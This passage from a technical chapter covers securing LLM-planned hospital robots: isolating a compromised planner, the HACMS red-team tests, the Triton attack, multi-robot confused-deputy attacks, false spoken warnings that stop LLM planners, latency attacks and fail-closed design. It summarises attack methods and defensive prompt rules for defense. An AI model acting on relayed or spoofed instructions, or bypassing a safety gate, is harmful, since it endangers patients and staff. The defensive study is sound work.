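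The same malicious code also changed the commands going to the arm. A filter's output therefore needs protection as well as its input, because code running between the filter and the motors can replace a corrected command with the original. On the delivery robot, the scanner should connect directly to the safety controller, and the safety controller directly to the drives. The main computer could still request 1.5 meters per second, but it would have no part in measuring the distance to the trolley or deciding whether the wheels may turn that fast.

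## Containing a compromised component

Suppose an attacker gains administrator rights on the edge server that runs the hospital robot's planner. They can replace the program around the language model and write its proposals themselves, so they don't need a misleading notice. The hospital can no longer rely on anything that program was supposed to do, including labeling text from the wall camera as untrusted.

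The attacker immediately has the planner's private key, the API key for the cloud model, the camera images and the delivery requests, which may name patients. They can send the gate any number of proposals and show false progress reports on the nurses' tablets.

Whether the attacker can also drive the robot depends on where the gate runs. In the pipeline that Nagaraja and colleagues describe, the program that dispatches commands runs on the edge server. If the gate runs there too, the attacker can stop it, replace it or copy its key. The gate therefore needs to be separated from the planner by a barrier that someone with administrator rights on the planner's side cannot remove.

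### Barriers between the planner and the gate

| Barrier | How it separates the two programs | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate user accounts | One operating system restricts which files and processes each program can use | Administrator rights |
| Containers | Each program has its own restricted view of a shared operating system | Administrator rights on the host, or a flaw in the shared system |
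| Hypervisor | Each program runs in a virtual machine with its own operating system | A flaw in the hypervisor, or a device that both machines control |
| Verified microkernel | A very small core, with a mathematical proof of its behavior, controls all access to memory and devices | Faulty hardware or a wrong configuration |
| Separate computers | The programs share only a communication link | A flaw in the program that reads the messages, or a shared password |

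The first two barriers fail immediately in this scenario, but they still help against an attacker who has taken over only the planner's process, which is a more common starting point.

A separate computer is the easiest barrier to understand, but it adds cost, weight and power consumption. It also does not protect the gate from the messages it has to read. *HACMS*, a case study by the US defense research agency DARPA, attributes a significant fraction of successful attacks to faulty parsers. The gate's parser is exposed to every byte the attacker sends, and JSON input can be deeply nested, oversized or malformed. A small isolated program can instead read the JSON and pass the gate only a fixed-length record with a skill number, a location number, a speed and a time. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that program can only send the gate a different record, which the gate checks as usual.

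Where a link needs to carry data in only one direction, a data diode enforces this in hardware, for example with an optical fiber with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The safety controller could report its status to the planner's computer this way, and an attacker who controlled that computer could read the reports but send nothing back over that link. Proposals have to travel toward the gate, so their link needs a filter instead.

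Shared passwords and update services can let an attacker bypass all these barriers. If one maintenance password opens both the edge server and the robot's gate, an attacker who finds it on the server can log in to the gate. If one update service installs software on both, whoever controls that service controls both. The planner may need a new model every few weeks, while the gate should change rarely, so the hospital can give them separate update servers and signing keys. The gate should also refuse to install older versions of its software, because a version with a known flaw still has a valid signature.

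### Two virtual machines on one rover

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) run an untrusted neural network and the safety software on one small computer, separated by a hypervisor. The untrusted virtual machine has the camera, the internet connection and the neural network. The safe virtual machine has the laser scanner, the safety monitor, a simple fallback controller and the only connection to the motors.

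The safe side and the untrusted side exchange data through two buffers in shared memory. The safe side can only write to one and only read from the other, and the untrusted side has the opposite rights. The network can therefore request a speed and a turning rate, but cannot send either to the motors. The monitor follows the Simplex rule and overrides the network when the network's commands could become dangerous.

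On a rover driving along a corridor, the monitor defines three zones by distance to the nearest obstacle. It limits speed to 1.5 meters per second in the outer zone and 1 meter per second in the middle zone, and stops the rover in the inner zone. After a stop, a person has to confirm before the network can drive again. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within its 100-millisecond cycle. More than 99 percent of round trips between the virtual machines took 10 microseconds or less, so the isolation barely affected the rover's response.

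Timing was much tighter in their other experiment, which balanced a rod on a motorized arm. Each control cycle lasted 4 milliseconds, and the round trip to the neural network took up to 3.98 milliseconds. The safe side checks whether a fresh command has arrived, so the fallback can take over if the untrusted side is late. The check also protects against an attacker who only slows the network down.

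Nesti and colleagues simulated an attack by letting an outside user double the speeds the network requested. The rover still finished its course, and the monitor slowed it near the walls. They acknowledge that this "might not be a proper cyber-attack". Nobody tried to break out of the untrusted virtual machine, so the test is evidence that the speed limits work, but not that the isolation is strong.

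Several details would need to change to defend against a real attacker. The monitor uses distances only ahead and at 45 degrees to each side, because the rover was supposed to drive only forward. The safe side has to enforce that rule itself, or an attacker could reverse the rover into someone. The monitor also ignores anything above the rover's height of half a meter, which would be unsafe for a taller hospital robot. The confirmation after a stop must also come through the safe side, or an attacker could send it.

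The rover's safe side also runs Linux and ROS 2, though without internet access or unnecessary services. This made existing drivers easier to use, but it left far more software to trust than the small real-time operating system did in the rod experiment. The researchers also report that having to give each side its own network and USB ports complicated the design and testing.

### What the HACMS helicopter withstood

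DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program tested isolation against professional attackers. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 4,700-pound helicopter that can fly itself. Its mission computer communicates with the ground and manages the camera, while a separate flight computer controls the aircraft.

*A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that a red team of hired attackers compromised the original software within an hour. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by the developers of the program's microkernel, adds that the attackers could have crashed the helicopter or diverted it anywhere they chose.

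The new mission computer used that microkernel, seL4. It has about 10,000 lines of code, compared with 87,000 in the original mission software, not counting its Linux operating system. Its developers proved, with a computer checking each step, that the code meets its specification. They also proved that a program can never gain more rights than the system's access policy allows, or change data that the policy does not let it change.

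Boeing's engineers did most of the conversion in stages. They first moved the existing software unchanged into one virtual machine, which added no security by itself. They then divided the software into partitions and rewrote the critical ones, including communication, cryptography and mission management. The camera software stayed in a Linux virtual machine that everyone expected to have flaws.

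The red team received the design documents, source code and analysis results. Its tests became harder for the defenders over time.

| Test | What the red team had | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | The baseline helicopter | Control of the whole system |
| Hardened software, from outside | Six weeks | No access |
| Hardened software, from inside | Administrator rights in the camera's virtual machine | No access beyond that virtual machine |
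| In flight | Malicious camera software and an infected USB device | Some compromised subsystems, but no effect on safe flight |

In the flight tests, the camera software tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated restricted airspace, and the USB device tried to spread a virus from the data logger to the rest of the mission software. Neither attack succeeded. A safety pilot was aboard during the February 2017 flight and did not touch the controls, though DARPA mentions two pilots.

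This is much stronger evidence than the rover test, because the attackers were skilled and began with administrator rights inside the system. But DARPA's claim that the design "mathematically guaranteed" their confinement goes beyond the proofs. The microkernel's developers write that the link between their proofs and the security of the whole helicopter was still informal. Their confidentiality proof also does not cover timing channels, in which one program learns about another from how long operations take. The flight computer ran a commercial operating system without such proofs, which the team accepted because the mission computer shielded it from outside contact.

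Cofer and colleagues also assumed that an authorized operator may give any command, even one that crashes the aircraft. If a language model planner had the ground station's role, seL4 would therefore reliably deliver its harmful commands. The planner should instead take the camera software's position, where a compromised program can only send incorrect data to the mission manager. The mission manager has to check that data, as the gate does on the hospital robot.

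More recent work suggests that developers can isolate existing software without rewriting it. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran its unmodified multi-drone coordination software in a virtual machine on seL4 and completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included real hardware. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) proposes an seL4-based addition for existing drones that also secures their MAVLink messages.

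### Zones, conduits and the Triton attack

Industrial plants had to separate safety equipment from less trusted computers long before robots used language models. IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems, divides a plant into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of equipment with the same security requirements, and a conduit is a group of connections between zones. The designer chooses a target security level for each zone, from 1 (protection against casual or accidental misuse) to 4 (protection against skilled attackers with extensive resources).

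The hospital robot could have five zones.

| Zone | Equipment | What may enter |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital network | Staff tablets and the task-management service | Staff requests and status reports |
| Planning | The edge server, wall cameras and the connection to the cloud model | Delivery requests, model replies, video and status reports |
| Authorization | The gate and its record of missions | Proposals, signed missions, proposed velocities and signed position data |
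| Motion | Navigation software and the controller | Approved goals, velocity commands and sensor data |
| Safety | The safety scanner, safety controller and drives | Speed requests within fixed limits |

The planning zone has no conduit to the motion or safety zones, so an attacker on the edge server has to go through the gate. An attacker who also defeats the gate is still bound by the safety controller's limits.

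The standard calls for a separate zone for safety-related equipment. If the designer cannot separate it from other equipment, the whole shared zone counts as safety-related. If a robot's safety equipment shared a zone with the language model's computer, that computer would have to meet the strictest requirements, which is unrealistic.

The 2017 Triton attack showed how a safety system can lose its independence. The attackers targeted a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia that used Triconex safety controllers, which shut down a process when it becomes dangerous. The security company FireEye, which responded to the incident, reported that the attackers had gained remote access to an engineering workstation used to program these controllers. From there, they installed malicious software that could change the controllers' programs. A physical key switch on each controller should have prevented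 changes during operation, but staff had left the switches in the programming position.

Some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the process down, which led to the attack's discovery. Nobody was hurt. If the attackers had succeeded unnoticed, they could have disabled the shutdown function and then used the ordinary control system to cause a dangerous condition.

The safety controllers were separate devices with their own programs, but attackers could reprogram them through a computer reachable over the network. A robot's safety controller has the same weakness if a technician configures it from a laptop that also connects to the edge server. The hospital should keep a dedicated laptop for this work and disconnect it afterwards. If the controller has a key switch, the robot should be unable to drive while the switch is in the programming position, so that staff notice when someone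 forgets to turn it back.

### Government guidance on AI in industrial control

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from security agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). It is for operators of critical infrastructure and covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment.

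The agencies ask operators to follow four principles:

1. Understand the risks of AI, follow a secure development process and train staff.
2. Decide whether the task justifies using AI, and manage the associated data, suppliers and integration problems.
3. Establish rules for who is responsible for the AI, and keep testing it.
4. Build in human oversight and fail-safe mechanisms, and include AI in plans for responding to incidents.

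The guidance also warns that attackers can manipulate AI to bypass safety measures and lists prompt injection among the risks. It says ordinary protections such as access control, auditing and encryption still apply.

CISA and its partners use the Purdue model, which arranges industrial computers in levels from sensors and motors at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. They place predictive machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3. Language models typically belong at levels 4 and 5, where they may analyze data exported from the control network. A robot planner departs from this arrangement because it sends proposals down toward the motors, so that downward path needs the most protection.

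People who come to depend on AI may miss a danger that the AI fails to detect, and they may lose the skill to operate equipment without it. If the hospital disconnects a compromised robot, nurses and porters still have to deliver the medicine, so they need a manual procedure and occasional practice with it.

In May 2026, CISA (2026) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released further joint guidance, this time on AI agents in general. The risks they named include emergent behavior, unclear accountability and privilege escalation, in which an agent gains rights it should not have. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*, lists least privilege, close monitoring, gradual deployment and mandatory human approval for high-risk actions among the recommended practices. For a robot, the human approval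 has to reach the gate by a route that the planner's computer does not control, because an attacker on that computer could otherwise forge it.

### Limiting what the robot can physically do

Every barrier may eventually fail, so the designer should also ask how much harm the robot could do if an attacker controlled its motors. This depends partly on choices made before anyone writes software.

Speed has a large effect because the energy of a collision grows with its square:

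*E* = ½*mv*²

A 60-kilogram robot moving at 1 meter per second has 30 joules of kinetic energy. At half that speed, it has 7.5 joules. Adding 40 kilograms of cargo at 1 meter per second raises the energy to 50 joules. If the wheels' gearing prevents higher speeds, no software change can make the robot go faster on level ground.

The table gives possible choices for the delivery robot.

| Property | Design choice | What an attacker could no longer do | Cost to the hospital |
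|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Gearing that limits the robot to 1 meter per second | Hit someone at running speed | Longer deliveries |
| Force | Motors only strong enough for the loaded robot on the hospital's ramps | Pin someone against a wall with much greater force | Trouble with steeper ramps |
| Payload | An arm that can lift 2 kilograms | Lift or drop heavy equipment | Staff have to carry larger packages |
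| Reach | An arm that reaches only the pharmacy shelf and the robot's own compartment | Touch a patient in bed or an infusion pump | Shelves need to be at a suitable height |
| Tools | A soft gripper, with no blades or heating elements | Cut or burn someone with the robot's own tools | Staff have to open packages |
| Rooms | Doors that only the hospital's access system can open | Enter a closed office or storeroom | Someone has to approve new routes |

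These limits do not remove every danger. A slow robot can still knock over a frail patient, and a soft gripper can pick up a scalpel if someone leaves one on the shelf. The room limit fails when someone leaves a door open, but a magnetic strip across the threshold, with a sensor wired to the safety controller, could stop the robot there.

The cargo needs limits as well. If the robot carries one patient's medicine at a time, one wrong delivery affects fewer people. The compartment lock can have its own badge reader, so that the planner's computer cannot open it. The pharmacy could also exclude medicines that would be especially dangerous if the wrong person got them. Cameras should cover only the areas the task requires, since an attacker who cannot move the robot may still watch patients.

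This approach suits a machine that does one task. A humanoid that lifts patients, opens doors and handles tools needs the strength and reach that the measures in the table would remove, so its designer has to rely more on changeable limits in the safety controller and on restricting where the robot works. A hospital that needs only deliveries therefore has a security reason to buy the less capable machine.

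### How one robot can mislead the others

A compromised robot that cannot enter a restricted room may still get another robot to enter it. Security researchers call the second robot a confused deputy, a program that uses its own legitimate rights for someone who lacks them.

*When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks on simulated teams of three to nine robots. An outside attacker could only talk to one robot. An inside attacker controlled one robot's agent and could send messages in its name. Neither could alter the models, the middleware or the central planner.

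The teams communicated in three ways. In the peer arrangement, robots exchanged messages directly. In the mixed arrangement, a central planner wrote an initial plan and the robots discussed it among themselves. In the central arrangement, robots reported only to the planner, which revised the plan. The table shows the share of possible unsafe actions that occurred when the robots' prompts included safety rules, averaged over GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B.

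| Arrangement | Task | Outside attacker | Inside attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | Warehouse patrol | 70% | 85% |
| Peer | Hospital privacy | 51% | 93% |
| Peer | Escort of hazardous cargo | 64% | 71% |
| Mixed | Patrol with ground robots and drones | 88% | 40% |
| Mixed | Matching items to carriers | 23% | 37% |
| Central | Patrol with ground robots and drones | 14% | 25% |
| Central | Matching items to carriers | 18% | 27% |

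In the hospital task, unsafe actions included entering protected places and using a camera there. The figures for an inside attacker exclude the robot the attacker already controlled, so they measure harm done through other robots.

The central arrangement did better than the mixed one on both tasks they shared, especially against an outside attacker during the patrol. The comparison with the peer arrangement is less certain because its tests used different tasks. Results also varied by model. In the patrol task under the mixed arrangement, an inside attacker caused 6 of 8 possible violations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and none with GPT-4o.

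The paper's abstract emphasizes the worst results. Its 88.3 percent figure for the central arrangement comes from GPT-3.5-Turbo with the safety rules removed. With the rules in place, that model committed 38 percent of the possible violations in the same task. All the models tested are older than today's leading ones, and the researchers leave validation on larger teams of real robots to future work.

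Safety rules in the prompt helped robots recognize unsafe requests, raising their average score on a separate test from about 66 to 91 out of 100. The rules were much less effective when another robot relayed the attacker's claim. In the warehouse patrol, an outside attacker still caused an average of 5.6 of 6 possible violations with Qwen3. A robot that would reject a stranger's order to leave its area may leave when a teammate reports that the next area needs inspection.

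The researchers' defense, CPV Gate, checks whether a message has supporting evidence, such as a local inspection. The version they tested attached a warning to unsupported messages rather than blocking them. Across six combinations of arrangement and attacker, all with Qwen3 and with only three runs each, the average violation rate fell from 70.0 to 36.6 percent. Some robots still acted on the false claim because a warning leaves the decision to the model.

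If the receiving robot's signed mission does not include the next area, its own gate blocks it from going there, no matter what another robot reports. The hospital can also adopt the central arrangement, in which robots report to its task-management service instead of instructing one another. That service should check the content of a robot's report even when the robot's signature is valid.

Malicious software can also spread between robots. At the GEEKCon security event in Shanghai in 2025, the security company DARKNAVY demonstrated an attack on Unitree humanoids. According to press reports, its researchers took over one robot through voice commands, and that robot then compromised a second one, which had no internet connection, over a short-range wireless link. UniPwn could have spread between robots in a similar way. A stage demonstration does not show how often such an attack would work.

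Disconnecting the hospital's robots from the internet would therefore not be enough. Robots should not accept software updates from one another. Staff also need a way to cancel one robot's missions, revoke its certificate and block its messages while the others continue working.

Some information comes from only one robot. In the earlier search mission with a drone and a ground robot, a forged position inside the permitted area would probably pass the gate. A second drone could confirm the position before the ground robot leaves, but it would have to make its own observation, because relying on the first drone's report would repeat the error.

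## Delay, lost links and attacks that stop the robot

When the gate blocks a command, the robot is still in the corridor and may be moving or carrying something. The same is true when a link drops, a check takes too long or the hospital disconnects a compromised robot. The designer has to decide in advance what the robot does next.

### Where each machine can safely stop

The minimal-risk state is the condition a machine should reach when it cannot continue. The idea comes from road vehicles. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a vehicle cannot complete its trip. ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) sets minimum requirements for the maneuvers that lead to it.

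The right state depends on the place and the fault. Connected Automated Driving's *minimal risk condition* gives the examples of a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault, which pulls onto the hard shoulder, and a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward sensor, which halts immediately. The right state varies even more among robots, and for some of them an immediate stop is dangerous.

| Machine | If the motors lose power at once | A suitable minimal-risk state | What must keep working |
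|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery cart | It halts, perhaps in front of a fire door | Parked with the brakes on, clear of doors and exits | Brakes, and steering and a scanner for a short drive |
| Drone in flight | It falls | Landed on clear ground with the rotors off | Flight controller, position estimate and battery reserve |
| Arm holding a load | It may sag or drop the load | Load set down, or joints locked with the gripper closed | Joint brakes and a gripper that holds without power |
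| Robot supporting a patient | The patient may fall | Patient seated or lying down with a caregiver present; until then, hold still | Power for the support and a way to call for help |

A two-legged robot is like the drone because it needs continuous active control to keep its balance, as Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* points out. The patient-support case falls outside ISO 10218-1, the ISO safety standard for industrial robots, which excludes lifting people from its scope (ISO, 2025). Personal care robots have their own standard, ISO 13482, and ISO's (2019) guidance on it includes a mobile servant robot as a worked example.

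Every robot must be able to reach this state without the planner, because a slow, disconnected or manipulated planner may be the reason the robot cannot continue.

### A time budget from model call to motor

Chepuri and Srivastava add up the time their gates need for one action:

*T*<sub>total</sub> = *T*<sub>N</sub> + *T*<sub>V</sub> + *T*<sub>P</sub> + *T*<sub>A</sub> + *T*<sub>L</sub> + *T*<sub>S</sub>

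The total delay includes planning time and the time needed to normalize the action, verify the signature, check the mission policy, collect approvals, write the log and check physical safety. The gate can verify the signature once per mission and store the result, which leaves mostly simple comparisons for each action. Waiting for a supervisor may take far longer than all the computing.

The table combines measurements from several systems, so it shows the scale of each step rather than the timing of any one robot.

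| Step | Time | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Planner call | Usually 1 to 3 seconds, sometimes over a minute | Before the drive |
| Planner call plus a second model as verifier | 8 to 9 seconds | Before the drive |
| Logical check of one plan step | 1 to 2 seconds | Before the drive |
| Mission, precondition and expiry checks | Should take milliseconds | At dispatch |
| Camera check for people nearby | 35 to 58 milliseconds | Running continuously in the safety system |
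| Monitor that predicts the robot's motion | 0.03 milliseconds on average, 4 at worst | Inside a 50-millisecond driving loop |
| Torque limit | Must take less than 1 millisecond | Inside the motor loop |

*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (2026) describes its logical check as too slow for reactive tasks but suitable before execution. The verifier checks all the steps of a plan in parallel, so checking a long plan takes about as long as checking its slowest step.

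Like this table, *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) distinguishes a validator, which accepts or rejects a whole plan before use, from the filters and runtime monitors that act once execution begins. A validator can take seconds, but a filter or monitor has to finish within every cycle, so its worst time matters more than its average. For example, a check that usually takes 5 milliseconds but occasionally takes 80 does not fit in a 50-millisecond loop.

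Designers should also measure dispatch time instead of assuming that dispatch is instant. *Interpretable Robot Control via Structured Behavior Trees and Large Language Models* reports a motion command that took 1.9 seconds to dispatch, one of a group of commands that required the system to verify the robot's status first.

### Four meters during one check

The 8 to 9 seconds in the table are from Xie and Wei-Kocsis, whose second model compared each command with the user's request. If a robot keeps moving at 0.5 meters per second during that time, it travels

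0.5 m/s × 8 s = 4 m to 0.5 m/s × 9 s = 4.5 m

Suppose the planner proposes a left turn into a side corridor 1 meter ahead. By the time the approval arrives, the robot is 3 to 3.5 meters past the opening, so the turn would take it into a wall even if the verifier judged the original situation correctly.

If an approval holds only within a distance *r* of where the robot was when the check began, and the robot moves at speed *v*, the check must finish within *r*/*v*. For *r* = 0.5 meters and *v* = 0.5 meters per second, that is 1 second. With a 9-second check, the robot would have to slow to about 5.6 centimeters per second.

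Having the robot stand still during the check solves only part of the problem, because a patient walking at 1 meter per second covers 8 to 9 meters in that time. The slow verifier should therefore check things that will not change in nine seconds, such as whether the destination matches the nurse's request, and fast checks have to cover anything that can.

### Rechecking at dispatch

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to software agents that read something, such as a calendar, and later act as if it had not changed. An attacker can cause the change, but in a hospital corridor, ordinary traffic can also change the scene between a robot's check and its action.

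A fixed expiry time only partly addresses this, because a door can close before the command expires. In *Execution-Time Validation of Context-Carrying Action Intents in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), each program that proposes an action declares how long its decision stays valid and which physical conditions it relies on. The delivery robot's drive command might be valid for two seconds, provided the fire door is open and the medicine compartment is locked. The gate would check the time and both conditions just before releasing the command.

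Approvals also need an expiry time. *Approved Too Late* (2026) points out that checks by language models generally judge the situation at the time of the check and don't estimate how long the approval will stay valid.

The final check has to be quick, or it creates a new delay. *SAGE* (2026) compares each action with a symbolic record of the surroundings just before dispatch, without using a language model, and repairs the plan if a precondition fails. With four planners and 38 tasks, it blocked 206 invalid actions, such as putting an object into a closed container. On a separate benchmark, it made plans more valid but no better at achieving the right goal, so the comparison with the signed mission would still be needed.

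### Heartbeats and watchdogs

A command should also expire unless it is renewed. The controller can treat each velocity command as valid for 0.2 seconds and brake if no new one arrives in that time. A long drive can work the same way, with the gate renewing its permission every second while the mission remains valid.

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at fixed intervals to show that it is working. A watchdog is a timer that triggers a fallback when the heartbeat stops. If the gate sends a heartbeat every 50 milliseconds and the controller reacts after missing three in a row, a robot moving at 0.5 meters per second travels about 8 centimeters before it starts to brake.

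With a shorter limit, the robot reacts faster to a lost link but makes more unnecessary stops. Suppose a wireless link loses 1 percent of heartbeats independently. At 20 heartbeats a second, a robot that stops after two missing heartbeats in a row would stop about seven times an hour, and one that stops after three would stop about once in 14 hours. Real wireless losses tend to come in bursts, so the designer should measure them in the building, including the elevators.

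The heartbeat must come from the same loop that performs the checks. Otherwise, another part of the program may keep sending it after the checks have frozen. The heartbeat also needs authentication and replay protection, as commands do, or an attacker could forge or replay it to hide a failure.

The right response depends on which component stops sending messages. If the planner stops, the robot can finish its approved drive and then park. If the gate stops, the controller should take the robot to its minimal-risk state, and if the controller stops, the safety controller has to act. Chepuri and Srivastava warn against letting the controller accept the planner's raw output when the gate crashes. An attacker could then bypass the gate by crashing it.

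### False warnings that exploit caution

A planner that responds to warnings is safer around people, but anyone who can imitate a warning can stop it. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, studied attackers who make short, plausible safety announcements near a robot. An attacker could do this with a hidden loudspeaker, or reach a whole fleet by compromising a cloud transcription service. Neither method requires access to the planner or a request that it break a rule.

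The researchers simulated a home robot with 25 functions. They gave four models a picture of a household scene, a task and a transcript of nearby speech with one of 15 false warnings or stop orders added. They compared an ordinary system prompt with six that contained a defensive rule. The table covers the five most effective messages. "Any disruption" includes stops, false alarms to people, and replies that acknowledge the warning instead of continuing the task.

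| Rule in the prompt | Robot stopped, average of four models | Any disruption, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 45–96% |
| Obey only registered voices | 57.8% | 44–100% |
| Compare the warning with the camera image | 30.6% | 11–86% |
| Slow down and ask the operator instead of stopping | 24.2% | 25–100% |
| Reason through four checks first | 22.0% | 14–100% |
| Distrust all audio | 11.7% | 5–98% |
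| Wait for three consistent warnings in five seconds | 9.1% | 5–87% |

Across all 15 messages, models without a defensive rule stopped in 9.6 to 40.4 percent of trials, compared with less than 0.5 percent of trials with no false warning.

The rules often changed the kind of disruption without removing it. When told to distrust all audio, Qwen3-VL-32B stopped in only 10 percent of trials but was disrupted in 98 percent, mostly because it kept acknowledging the warnings. The rule itself caused some of this disruption, since the attack added only 31.5 percentage points to the rate without an attack. The rule also made the robot less safe, because all four models responded to fewer than 7 percent of genuine hazards when following it.

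The voice rule did poorly because a model cannot verify a voice from a transcript. Counting warnings has a different weakness, since three different false warnings stopped the robot in 79 to 98 percent of trials, compared with 38 to 74 percent for a single one. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treated the warnings as independent evidence, even though they all came through one microphone.

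Safety training does not appear to be the main cause. A version of Qwen with that training largely removed stopped in 14.5 percent of trials, compared with 13.8 percent for the original. The experiments used no physical robot and tested only changes to the prompt. They are good evidence that a prompt is the wrong place for this defense, but do not show how well other defenses would work.

### Making the planner slow

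Other attacks leave the robot waiting for an answer. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys inputs that make a model do much more work than usual. A single input of ordinary size can be enough, so limiting the number of requests may not help. Chen, Li and colleagues found in *NaturalSloth* that harmless-looking instructions can trigger excessively long output, which also leaves less capacity for other customers of a shared service. The attacks in *OTora* keep the agent's answer correct but make the agent reason more or use tools more, so checking the answer would not reveal them.

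Altered images can freeze models that produce movements directly. Steinberg and Gal cite FreezeVLA, a 2025 attack that did this in 76.2 percent of cases.

Gu and colleagues list factors that determine whether a delay in the model makes the robot fail, including the spare time before a deadline, existing timeouts, queues that build up and the fallback for a late result. If the delivery robot finishes planning before it departs, a three-minute delay leaves it parked at the pharmacy, but the same delay is dangerous when the robot needs a new plan to move away from a fire door.

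They recommend work budgets, which limit how much enters an expensive stage. Limiting only the stage's results does not save the time already spent computing them. For the planner, the designer can cap the number of objects in the scene description, the length of the output and the number of tool calls. The gate also needs a deadline after which it discards the plan, even if the plan would have been correct.

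### Failing closed without stranding the robot

A gate that fails closed refuses an action whenever it cannot complete a check. It will do so in normal operation as well as under attack. In a demonstration with a desktop arm, the verifier in *SLoSa* (2026) rejected 13 of 30 plans from one small planner and 11 of 30 from another.

In the experiments of *Verify2Act* (2026), a robot that runs out of replanning attempts executes its unverified plan instead of stopping. That may be reasonable in a study of task success with colored blocks. On a hospital robot, an attacker could get an unverified plan executed just by keeping the verifier from approving anything until the attempts ran out.

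Chepuri and Srivastava propose failing closed for mission actions but authorizing a few emergency actions in advance. Their examples are stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and requesting human help. A separate policy restricts when each action is available.

Those restrictions have to suit the particular robot. Releasing force frees a hand trapped under a robot's arm, but it could drop a patient the robot is supporting. The delivery robot's set might include braking, driving slowly to the nearest marked bay and calling staff, with the compartment locked throughout. These actions should run in conventional software on the robot, so that they still work when the gate or the network fails. Attackers will be able to trigger some of them, which is another reason to include only actions that do little harm when triggered unnecessarily.

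### Should a stop request need authentication?

Let *p* be the probability that a stop request is genuine, *H* the harm from ignoring a genuine one and *C* the cost of an unnecessary stop. Stopping has the lower expected cost when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*)

If ignoring a genuine stop request does 1,000 times as much harm as an unnecessary stop, the robot should stop even if only one request in a thousand is genuine. A slow delivery cart should therefore obey anyone nearby who presses its stop button or shouts for it to stop, since a patient about to be hit has no registered voice profile and no time to log in.

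For a drone or a patient-support robot, an abrupt stop can injure someone, which makes *C* much larger. The remedy is to have a stop request start a landing or make the robot hold its position. Requiring a password instead would leave a person in danger without help.

Stop requests sent over the network should require authentication, because one remote attacker could otherwise stop every robot in the hospital at once. An expired certificate could then block a genuine request, so staff also need a way to stop the robots by withholding the heartbeat. Authentication cannot prevent an attacker from stopping the robots by jamming the wireless link, since jamming also cuts off the heartbeat.

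Restarting after a stop should require authentication, except after a brief automatic pause. Rate limits should apply to the actions that follow a stop, such as new planner calls and alerts to staff, but never to stop requests themselves, because even the fourth request in an hour may be a response to a real emergency. After several unexplained stops, the robot can park and wait for someone to look for the cause.

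Steinberg and Gal recommend moving the decision out of the language model and into voice verification in the speech system, hardware interlocks or a separate safety classifier. They tested none of these. Voice verification suits orders that change a mission, but not a bystander's cry to stop. A small program on the robot could recognize stop words and signal the safety controller directly. The robot would then pause, check its scanner and continue slowly if the way was clear. The robot could also check a claim that a motor is overheating against that motor's temperature sensor.

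Someone with a loudspeaker could still delay the robot by repeating the warning, but that person could also stand in its way. Steinberg and Gal acknowledge that their attack needs much the same access as simpler sabotage. Recognizing stop words on board the robot at least prevents a compromised transcription service from stopping the whole fleet.

### Planning in the cloud or on the robot

| | Cloud model | Server in the building | Computer on the robot |
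|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Fails with the internet link or the provider | Fails with the local network or the server | Keeps working without a network |
| Delay | Can be fast on average, with occasional long waits | Usually short, but depends on the wireless link | Steadier, but limited by the robot's hardware |
| Exposure | Images and requests leave the hospital | Data stays in the building, but one server may control many robots | Few network attacks, but a stolen robot may contain the model and its data |

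The difference in average delay between running a model remotely and running it on the robot can be small. *Qwen-RobotNav Technical Report* (2026) measured 196 milliseconds for its navigation model on a remote server, including network delay, and 204 milliseconds on the robot. The remote version's delay varied more and occasionally spiked, so the researchers consider the onboard version more robust for tasks such as tracking.

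A stronger server can make a larger difference to delay. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports delay up to about three times lower on a nearby server than on the robot. It also cites earlier work in which onboard computing shortened battery life by up to about 45 percent. A flat battery also stops a robot, so onboard planning does not improve availability in every respect.

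Wireless coverage can vary within one building. *Communication-Aware Robot Execution for Cloud Inference under Spatially Heterogeneous Connectivity* (2026) describes earlier remedies such as running copies of a service on several servers and choosing between network interfaces. Copies help when one server fails, but a robot in an elevator without a signal can't reach any of them.

*Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026) describes a system that splits the work between two models. A cloud model sends slowly changing information about the task, and a smaller model on the robot chooses movements from current camera images. The researchers tested only certain patterns of delay, and they say the system still needs timestamps and a local fallback to handle a long disconnection.

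The delivery robot can divide the work the same way with simpler parts. A cloud model or a server in the building plans the whole trip before departure, while the gate, the signed mission and the obstacle sensors stay on the robot. If the link drops at 14:20, the robot can continue to Station 101 under its existing permission, but it cannot accept a new destination. If it is still in the corridor at 14:30, the mission expires and the robot may drive only to the nearest marked bay, where it waits with P1 locked inside.

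## Testing a design and the rules it must meet

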